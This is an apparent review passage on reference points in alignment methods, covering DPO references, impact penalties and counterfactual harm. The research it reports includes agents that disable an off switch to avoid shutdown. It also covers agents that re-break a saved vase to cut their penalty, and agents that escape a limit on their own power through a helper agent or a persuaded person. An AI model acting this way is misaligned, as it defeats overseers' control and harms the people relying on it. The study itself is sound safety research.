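Developers sometimes want both answers to become less likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and a dataset that pairs answers worth 8 with answers worth 6. Training this model to give the preferred answers more often would make it worse. The situation is realistic, since models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback.

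Their remedy is to choose explicitly whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. One version of their loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while another lowers both. To choose between them, the developer has to know whether the preferred answers are better than the model's own. Even then, lowering both doesn't determine which other answers become more likely.

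D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also built pairs by having GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to the model's own answers. The two answers in each pair shared more words than those in three comparison datasets, and training on them gave the best results. This seems to contradict Razin's advice to use clearly distinct answers, but both findings may hold, because answers can share many words without having a high CHES score. The tests also differed, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured general ability rather than refusals.

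### What the remedies cost

Filtering discards most of the data. In Razin's experiment, keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that similar pairs may still contain useful information, even if a loss based on the gap cannot use it safely. Adding a term for the preferred answer keeps every pair, but the developer has to tune its weight and the preferred answers have to be worth imitating.

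Pipano and colleagues instead change the deviation measure. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides β by each answer's probability ratio, so an answer that has fallen to half its reference probability gets twice the weight. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the untrained model.

| Passes over the data | DPO's win rate | SquaredPO's win rate |
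|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred answers that DPO made less probable in the first training pass, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. SquaredPO prevented most of the damage from long training, but neither method improved much on the untrained model. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks.

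Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model, so the developer has to train one but doesn't have to run reinforcement learning. They train the policy so that the gap between its log-ratios for two answers matches the difference in their rewards, which gives the gap a finite target. This did better than DPO on biased preference data and about as well on unbiased data. The new loss still uses differences, so it needs a varied set of answers to determine the overall level of their probabilities.

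### The choice and strength of the reference

The reference affects how well DPO works, even though it cannot fix displacement. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with different values of β. The table gives the models' scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
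|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | unusable output |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier projects, but only slightly above values that did harm. At low β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed enormously, and some tokens became about 22,000 times less probable on average. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, so answers grew longer. A constraint on whole answers did not prevent these extreme changes in single tokens.

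Researchers disagree about what β means. Liu and colleagues treat a larger β as a stricter constraint, while *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats it as stronger pressure from the preferences. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) explains that β scales both the gap and the gradient. The push on a pair with gap g is β/(1 + e^(βg)), so a larger β pushes harder at first but weakens much sooner as the gap grows. At the start, the push is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01. Once the gap reaches 50 nats, it is 0.0007 for β = 0.1 and 0.0038 for β = 0.01.

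A stronger model can be a better reference, but only if it suits the model being trained. In Liu's experiments, Mistral 7B scored 20.25 with a later Mistral model as its reference and 16.25 with its own starting point as the reference. With the same later Mistral model as its reference, Tulu scored 7.85, lower than before training. *Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a reference that has already learned from the same preferences, and describes the reference's role as weighting the training pairs rather than constraining the policy.

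The reference can also weaken training on a pair before the policy has learned to favour the preferred answer. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), Yuan, Yu and colleagues consider pairs where the reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Suppose the reference favours the rejected answer by 3 nats and the policy, after some training, favours it by only 1. The policy still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one, but it has gained 2 nats relative to the reference. With β = 1, the push on this pair has already shrunk from 0.5 to 0.12. Even a reference that had been through preference training gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

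Their fix treats the reference as neutral on such pairs, which raises the push in the example to 0.73. On their benchmarks, its average relative improvement over DPO was 41.2%. The new loss still subtracts one answer's score from the other's, so a stronger push could also displace more probability. The benchmarks measured the quality of answers to general instructions, so they would not reveal a fall in refusals.

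## Impact penalties that compare the world with its start or with an inactive agent

The references so far have been models, but an impact penalty compares states of the world. It is meant to prevent side effects, which are changes an agent makes that its task doesn't require. For example, an agent told to remove a computer virus might also delete harmless files.

A penalty on change in general also covers side effects that the designer didn't foresee. Turner and colleagues expect designers to get the reward wrong at first and correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that people will later want other tasks done in the same place, such as putting flowers in a vase, which is impossible if the agent has broken it. Both arguments are reasons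 to penalise the loss of options in particular.

### Two baselines

A starting-state baseline compares the world with its state when the agent started. This works well if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Designers usually compute it by simulating an agent that repeats a no-op. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use a stricter version in which the AI never starts. They suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the world in which the signal arrived with the world in which it didn't. This differs from repeating a no-op because even an idle machine affects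 people who know that it is running. They therefore also want to seal the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on.

The inaction baseline is what happens by default, which need not be good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that researchers on side effects use it to measure impact, not to judge performance. They reason that if something bad would have happened anyway, the agent didn't cause it. This reasoning fails when people depend on the agent to act. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes over a moving car from its driver. The baseline is a contaminated reference here because the car crashes if the agent does nothing, so an agent that causes the same crash has a deviation of zero.

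### Measuring the difference

Most of the measures build on reachability. R(x; y) is the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from state x to state y, where N is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the probability of ever getting there. For a current state s and a baseline state b, Krakovna and colleagues compare three measures:

- Unreachability = 1 − R(s; b)
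- Relative reachability = the average over all states x of max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )
- Attainable utility = the average over a set of auxiliary goals g of | V_g(b) − V_g(s) |

V_g(s) is the highest reward the agent could get from state s if g were its goal.

Suppose a room contains two identical vases, which the agent can break but not repair. The room has three possible states, with two, one or no vases intact, and both are intact in the baseline. One auxiliary goal is to display flowers, which earns 0.5 per intact vase. The other is to make a mosaic, which earns 0.5 per broken vase. The penalties below assume no discounting.

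| Vases intact | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Unreachability reaches its maximum when the agent breaks the first vase. Relative reachability rises by a third with each broken vase, because one more of the three states becomes unreachable. Breaking a vase lowers the attainable reward for flowers by 0.5, but the attainable reward for the mosaic stays at 1, since the agent can always break whatever is left. The average change across the two rewards is 0.25 per vase.

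The choice of γ and the decision whether to penalise gains in ability also matter in the experiments. With γ below 1, even a reversible change incurs a penalty, because undoing it takes time. As defined above, relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, while attainable utility penalises any change, but both measures can be defined either way.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares, where an agent learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes. They tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. They averaged results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the harmful behaviour scored 0. A real designer would not have the hidden measure to help choose a weight, so these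 scores show each penalty at its best.

In the sushi restaurant described earlier, the agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without taking the customer's food off the belt. It scored 0.8 with no penalty, but 0 when relative reachability or attainable utility used the starting-state baseline. Both measures wrongly penalised the agent for the customer's meal, so it took the food away, a response researchers call interference. The unreachability measure didn't cause interference, but only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1.

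With the inaction baseline, every measure did nearly perfectly. Krakovna and colleagues explain why in their 2020 paper, using a formal test for interference. The test is whether any behaviour scores better than the default when the task reward is removed and only the penalty remains. If the default is to do nothing and the world contains no chance events, doing nothing matches the inaction baseline exactly, so its deviation is zero and no other behaviour can score better.

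The inaction baseline failed in another world, where a belt carried a vase toward a drop. The agent earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase differed from the baseline at every later step. With discounted unreachability or relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. It scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting. The penalty for saving the vase is a false alarm, and because a broken vase matches the baseline, breaking it afterwards is a missed deviation.

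The undiscounted loss-only version of relative reachability avoided this because taking the vase off the belt removed none of the agent's options, so there was no penalty to escape. The starting-state baseline also worked, because the vase was intact at the start.

In the third world, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push it down into a corner, where it got stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it could still move. Either push made the original state unreachable, so unreachability gave both the maximum penalty of 1. The agent using this measure took the shorter route and scored 0 with every baseline, while agents using the other two measures scored close to 1. The extra harm of pushing the box into the corner is a missed deviation, because the harmless push received the same penalty.

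These worlds are tiny, and exact calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger ones. The 2020 paper replaced the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, provided an inactive agent could also have completed them. When the bonus was calculated exactly, it prevented all the side effects in the vase and box worlds that the paper tested. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent still caused an average of 0.22 side effects per episode in the box world, and 1.04 out of a possible 3 in a larger puzzle.

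Researchers now also study side effects in language-model agents. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel an agent will spend to avoid killing animals when its instructions never mention them. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines cases where reading something removes an option the agent needs. It notes that other recent tests of side effects in tool use focus on calls that change the state and assume that a read can at worst waste a call.

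### The off-switch test

The fourth gridworld concerns shutdown. The agent has to reach a goal, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent first disables an off switch. Turner and colleagues, who designed the gridworld, want the agent to leave the switch alone and give up the goal.

With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility let the agent disable the switch. The any-change versions prevented this. (The caption of the paper's table for this test names the vase world by mistake.)

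An agent that does nothing shuts down, and after that it can't reach any state or earn any reward, so its ability in the baseline is 0. Suppose an agent with a disabled switch has an ability of 0.9.

- The loss-only penalty is max(0 − 0.9, 0) = 0.
- The any-change penalty is |0 − 0.9| = 0.9.

Under the loss-only measure, disabling the switch is a missed deviation, so no penalty weight can prevent it. The measure won't penalise anything the agent does afterwards either, because the agent's ability in the baseline stays at 0 and its actual ability can't fall below that. The agent could break every vase in the building without penalty.

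Under the any-change measure, disabling the switch can still be an outweighed deviation, meaning that the reward exceeds the penalty. If reaching the goal earns 50 and takes ten steps after the agent would have been shut down, the penalty adds up to 9λ, so the weight λ has to exceed about 5.6 to deter the agent. With a lower weight, the agent disables the switch and accepts the penalty, which it can then reduce by destroying its own options. If this damage lowers its ability from 0.9 to 0.8, the penalty per step falls from 0.9λ to 0.8λ.

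The problem seems to come from the baseline and the measure together. The baseline correctly predicts a shutdown. Counting only losses also seems reasonable, since designers rarely mind if an agent becomes better at what they want. But if the baseline agent has no abilities, a loss-only measure has no losses to penalise. The bonus for future tasks shares this weakness, because in worlds without chance events it creates the same incentives as loss-only relative reachability. A baseline in which the AI never starts would be worse for any measure of the AI's own abilities, since they would be zero from the first step. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by measuring features of the world instead.

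Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that planned with a perfect model of the world. With the inaction baseline, loss-only relative reachability failed the test and any-change attainable utility passed. Because two teams got this result with different algorithms, it is fairly solid for gridworlds of this kind. But it depends on how designers represent shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the failure disappears in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck but doesn't end the episode.

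The teams got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna's experiments, the agent left the switch alone under every measure, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner's agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was above 1. The choice of weight may explain the difference, since Krakovna's team picked the best of eight weights for each penalty, while Turner's default was 0.67.

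Combining Krakovna's results for all four worlds gives the following table.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, loss-only, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
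| Inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility, any change | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

No combination passes all four tests, and the discounted versions left out of the table did no better. With the inaction baseline, the vase and switch tests require opposite treatment of similar gains, since saving the vase and staying switched on both leave the agent able to do more than it could in the baseline. A measure that penalises only losses ignores both gains, while one that penalises any change penalises both. To treat them differently, the designer has to specify which gains are welcome.

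*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for the switch. The design keeps a penalty on any change in attainable utility and adds a separate term for any change in the probability that the switch works. Disabling the switch changes the separate term by 1, but could add as little as 1/30 to the average penalty if the switch were just one of 30 auxiliary goals. The weights rank waiting for human approval first, followed by the switch, honesty, low impact and finally the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, with large enough gaps between the weights, the best policy always waits for a person's decision and keeps the switch working. To use this design, designers need a reliable way to tell whether the switch works.

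An agent could also evade an any-change penalty by acting through others. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes how an agent could get around a limit on its own power by creating another agent. If it builds an independent helper, at little penalty, and then lets itself shut down, its own ability is 0 in both the real world and the baseline. The penalty is then |0 − 0| = 0, whatever the helper does. Persuading a person to act for it could have the same effect. A loss-only measure doesn't create an incentive to do this, but it allows the agent to gain power, and a powerful agent can do great harm without losing any of its abilities.

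### When an agent should undo its effects

Offsetting ruined the vase on the belt, but designers sometimes want it. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The inaction baseline is a world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is intact, so the penalty encourages the agent to close the door. The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing, removes this incentive along with the incentive for harmful offsetting.

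Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by their relation to the task. An open door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its effects, whereas an intact vase is the purpose of taking it off the belt. They suggest keeping the inaction baseline and giving the task reward at every step for as long as the result lasts. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 per step for the saved vase and 18 steps remain. If it has already received a single reward for saving the vase, it can avoid up to 9 in penalties by putting the vase back. If it instead receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, it gains a net 0.5 per step by leaving the vase alone.

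Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm in the states where it earns that reward. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward gradually. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing the task has a new reason to avoid being shut down, so preventing offsetting in the vase example this way could make the off-switch problem worse. They suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of completing the task and protecting only those from offsetting. This requires a causal model of the agent's surroundings, and they don't know how to extend the method to tasks without a goal state.

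Naiff and Goel think that short-term offsetting is often useful and rarely very harmful, but that reversing a change made long ago can do severe damage, because people may have built their plans around it. An inaction baseline that starts on the agent's first day does not distinguish between these cases. After ten years of useful work, the agent would still have an incentive to return the world to how it would have been without that work.

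### When every action looks large

All these penalties are based on the assumption that a harmless action leaves the world close to the baseline, but small differences grow in a chaotic world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The change is enormous compared with a world without the AI, even though making the breakfast wasn't dangerous.

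If every action incurs a large penalty, the agent does nothing until the designer lowers the weight. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering it may also let real harm through. Suppose a careful route earns 10 and deviates from the baseline by 1, while a harmful shortcut earns 10.5 and deviates by 2. Any weight between 0.5 and 10 makes the agent choose the careful route. Now suppose chaotic effects add 100 to both deviations. Above a weight of about 0.103 the agent does nothing, and below it the agent takes the shortcut, so no weight makes it choose the careful route. The shortcut is an outweighed deviation, because it still incurs a larger penalty than the careful route, but at such a low weight the difference is at most about 0.1, less than the extra 0.5 the shortcut earns.

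A more capable agent makes this worse, because it can predict more of the distant consequences of its actions. Naiff and Goel give an extreme example, which they credit to Armstrong. An AI calculates that its work has pushed the Earth very slightly to one side, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the penalty depends on how much mass moves, the penalty for killing everyone on Earth is tiny by comparison.

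Overman and Bayati adjust the weight during use, raising it after each observed harm and lowering it otherwise, so this method depends on someone noticing the harm.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of two histories. If Alice's chance of winning is 50% with or without the AI, as far as anyone can predict, then the breakfast has no impact. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and group worlds that agree on all of them into cells. One of their proposed penalties is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell. KL divergence wouldn't work on the ungrouped worlds. It would be infinite, because the AI is on in one set and off in the other.

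However, averaging over chance events can blur the distinction between damage the agent causes and damage that would have happened anyway. The 2020 paper considers a room where a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor, but it shouldn't break the vase the other 90% of the time either. To get both right, the penalty has to compare the agent's world with a baseline in which the same chance events occur, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do that outside a simulation.

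A penalty based on the largest change in any single cell's probability can also miss a catastrophe. Suppose that without the AI, the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells. With the AI, it is equally likely to fall into any of a million other cells, in all of which everyone is dead. Each cell's probability has changed by at most one in a million, so the penalty is only one in a million. Total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of sets of outcomes, would be 1, its maximum.

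## Impact penalties that compare each action with doing nothing

Under the inaction baseline, the agent that saved a vase from the belt later put it back to reduce its penalty. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. At each step, the penalty compares the current state with the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

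The agent then incurs a penalty for the vase only once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, the vase stays intact whether or not the agent acts, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The comparison starts from the previous step, so it also includes whatever people have done so far in response to the agent.

### Attainable utility preservation

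The main method built on this baseline is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which comes from the same paper. It penalises any change in attainable utility. For auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The agent's training reward is the task reward minus λ times

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)| / Σ Q_i(s, no-op)

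The division makes λ easier to set. In the gridworlds Turner and colleagues used, the agent typically earns 1 for reaching its target, which ends the episode, so it can no longer earn auxiliary reward. The penalty for that last step is therefore 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task.

AUP relies on different goals having a lot in common. Broken factory equipment gets in the way of many goals, probably including some that the designer forgot to specify. An agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals may protect the important ones too. In one test world, about five random goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. A version of AUP that planned with a perfect model passed all five gridworld tests, including those for offsetting and for disabling an off switch.

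*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and which has billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells, while a hidden score measured how much it disturbed green patterns that the reward ignored. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

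| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% of those without a penalty |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% of that without a penalty | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

This is good evidence that AUP can limit disturbance in a busy world with little loss of reward, especially since the researchers tuned its settings on only one of the four tasks. They could not explain why several auxiliary goals worked worse than one. The hidden score also compared the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent, so it could not reveal harm that would have happened anyway.

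*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. A measure of the agent's own abilities can miss effects that the agent causes through another agent.

### Coffee on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the stepwise baseline compares the spill with the crash, so the agent isn't penalized for the spill.

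Suppose that a single moment of inaction makes the crash unavoidable and that coffee stains are permanent. The table shows whether the agent can still achieve each of two auxiliary goals (1 if it can, 0 if it can't) and the average penalty over both goals.

| | Steer carefully | Steer and spill the coffee | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a clean car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the next town | 1 | 1 | 0 |
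| Penalty for losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for any change | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and can no longer be clean. Spilling the coffee also makes a clean car impossible, so the spill and doing nothing score the same on that goal. A penalty that counts only losses is therefore the same for careful driving as for careless driving that spills the coffee. A penalty on any change, as in AUP, is worse because it is highest for careful steering, which keeps the car clean when a crash would not have. The agent can halve this penalty by spilling the coffee.

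Under the loss-only measure, the spill is a missed deviation that no value of λ can deter, because the reference already contains the damage. A penalty relative to inaction misses any harm that doing nothing would also cause. If inaction would cause the harm only with probability p, the penalty for the loss is 1 − p of its full size. With a 90% risk of a crash, the penalty for spilling the coffee is a tenth of what it would be in a parked car, and a modest reward for driving faster may outweigh it.

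Software agents can have similar jobs, where something breaks if they stop working. Suppose an agent keeps an online shop running, and the disk is almost full. Once the disk fills up, the database will fail and the shop will lose its order history. The agent can free space by deleting either temporary files or the order history. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent gets no penalty for losing the history, because inaction would also destroy it.

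Such mistakes are harder to correct than a chatbot's. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that a user can discard a bad answer, but an agent's tool calls change things outside the conversation, often irreversibly, and an early mistake can limit all later corrections. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on side effects in language-model agents has tested agents rather than trained them to avoid harm. The paper also mentions POLAR, a guard that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Such a guard could stop the deletion because it doesn't compare the action with inaction, but it could also block irreversible actions that the job requires.

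### Delayed effects and simulated inaction

The stepwise baseline also handles delayed harm poorly. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, and the vase breaks two steps later.

1. The agent puts the vase on the belt. The vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing, and the agent could still take it off again. There is little or no penalty.
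2. The agent does nothing. The baseline for this step is also to do nothing, so the penalty is zero.
3. The vase breaks. It would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at this step, so the penalty is zero again.

Once the agent has put the vase on the belt, the vase's position there is part of the reference, so the agent never incurs a penalty for breaking it. Inaction rollouts fix this by simulating what happens next at the moment the agent acts. One rollout starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline state, and the agent does nothing in both. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

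Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every future step k and weight each comparison by (1 − γ)γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks after two steps counts as 98% of a full loss, one that breaks after 100 steps as 37%, and one that breaks after 1,000 steps as 0.004%. Slow harm can therefore still go almost unpenalised. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler but misses effects that appear later.

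Rollouts made a large difference in Turner's off-switch test. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step the agent stays on. Without rollouts, disabling the switch at the first step changes the attainable reward by only 1, because the agent could still disable it after one idle step. With rollouts, the comparison is with an agent that has already shut down, so the change is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 for the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments. AUP without rollouts disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

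Rollouts need a good model of the world, and both teams used a perfect one. The rollouts also simulate the agent doing nothing after its action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a rollout, and they suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

Rollouts can also discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. In the earlier front-door example, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. A measure that penalises any change also penalises closing the door, because closing it changes the vase's future from broken to intact.

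Rollouts also don't solve the problem of the winding road. Steering once and then doing nothing still ends in a crash, only slightly later. A participant in the forum discussion *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes that the agent can therefore be penalised every time it turns the wheel to stay on the road. The penalty for spilling the coffee is still small. If the car would stay undamaged for three steps without steering and γ is 0.99, a penalty on losses counts the stain as about 3% of a full loss.

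### Harm that would have happened anyway

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in defining harm. On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula:

harm = expected value of max( utility under a default action − actual utility, 0 )

The expectation averages over what would have happened under the default action, given what did happen. The formula has the same form as a penalty on losses relative to inaction.

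Comparing an action with doing nothing can reveal harm that average results hide. Suppose an illness kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while drug B cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug 80% survive, but drug A kills nobody. Half of the patients drug B kills would have survived untreated, so it harms 10% of all patients.

The formula fails when another cause would have produced the same loss. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so by this formula the drone did no harm. Philosophers call this preemption, and the spilled coffee is a mild example. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by comparing effects only along certain causal paths, but Beckers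 and colleagues object that Richens's group doesn't explain how to choose the paths.

Beckers and colleagues instead ask what caused the loss. In their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of wellbeing, and if taking it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, we may hold other facts as they actually were. On the winding road, the car did not crash. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the spill, the car is clean, so the spill caused the stain. The spill counts as harm if the default is a clean car.

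This definition gives the right answer for the coffee, but someone has to choose the default, and reasonable people may disagree. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and the driver, Bob, is injured. If the only alternative was to do nothing, they call this harm but not "strict harm", because the collision would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and Bob would then have avoided any injury, they call it strict harm.

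Deciding whether an action caused harm is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect most models to be small enough to check every possibility, but an agent with access to many computer systems may need a much larger model. Overseers also cannot determine from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system's internal model attributes to its actions, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

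### Replacing inaction with a safe default

A simpler remedy is to compare each action with a safe policy instead of with doing nothing. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. A car that follows the road stays clean, so spilling coffee counts as a full loss and careful driving has no penalty. For the online shop's agent, the safe policy could be to delete only temporary files, and deleting the order history would then incur a penalty.

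However, the agent also receives no penalty for any harm that the default policy would cause. If the road-following policy drives too fast in fog, the agent can do the same without penalty. Beckers and colleagues make a similar objection to default actions in general. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If prescribing that medicine is the default action, then by definition the doctor did no harm.

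Another possible default is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as the baseline. This works only if the person can respond in time. In the example of the safety fence, the car's designers allow a driver ten seconds to react, but the collision is eight seconds away. If the driver does need that long, handing over control leads to the same crash as doing nothing.

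Lindner and colleagues say that experts can design safe defaults for some tasks, but that this is slow and not always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control, such as driving, as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there. Krakovna and colleagues also think it would be hard to define a default like following the road without reference to the task. Relying on safe defaults therefore loses some of the original appeal of impact penalties, because designers again have to work out what safe behaviour looks like in each task.

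### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use inaction as a reference. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a stepwise penalty with a reward for helping others. The researchers tested this in gridworlds based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child inside. In one world, a vat with a person trapped in it stood on the shortest route to the goal. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past and so rescued the person 98.7% of the time. With the penalty alone, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%, because the penalty treated smashing the vat, but not leaving the person inside, as a deviation from inaction. Adding the reward for helping raised the rate to 99.8%.

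Other proposals let the designer choose the reference. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured relative to a reference action that the designer fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. Overman and Bayati assume that their default action never causes loss, and list this assumption as a limitation.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses fixed defaults to insure the actions of software agents. The price of an action is its estimated risk minus the risk of a safe default that serves the same intention but commits to less. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, so an operator can't lower an action's price by choosing a risky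 default afterwards. Each agent has a risk budget. If an action's price might exceed the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person.

Such defaults work well for actions that can wait. In the online shop, if the agent only logs a proposal to delete the order history, the disk stays almost full. If nobody acts in time, the shop loses the history anyway, so the penalty for deleting it is zero. The penalty also depends on what the agent would do after the default. If it would go on to delete temporary files, the history would survive, and the penalty for deleting it is high. Chen's formula includes this assumption explicitly, and Chen acknowledges that the penalty is well defined only once the default and the agent's later behaviour are fixed.

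## Steering vectors measured from an average activation

Impact penalties compare states of the world, whereas activation steering compares averages of a model's internal activations. Developers compute a vector v from such a comparison and add it at one layer while the model writes:

new activation = activation + α × v

Here α sets the steering strength. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and needs little data. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents many concepts as directions in activation space.

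*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a network that generates particle-physics data, describes the difference in means as the most common way to get v. This is the average activation over examples that show the trait minus the average over examples that don't. If each pair of examples answers the same question, the question's topic contributes equally to both averages and cancels out.

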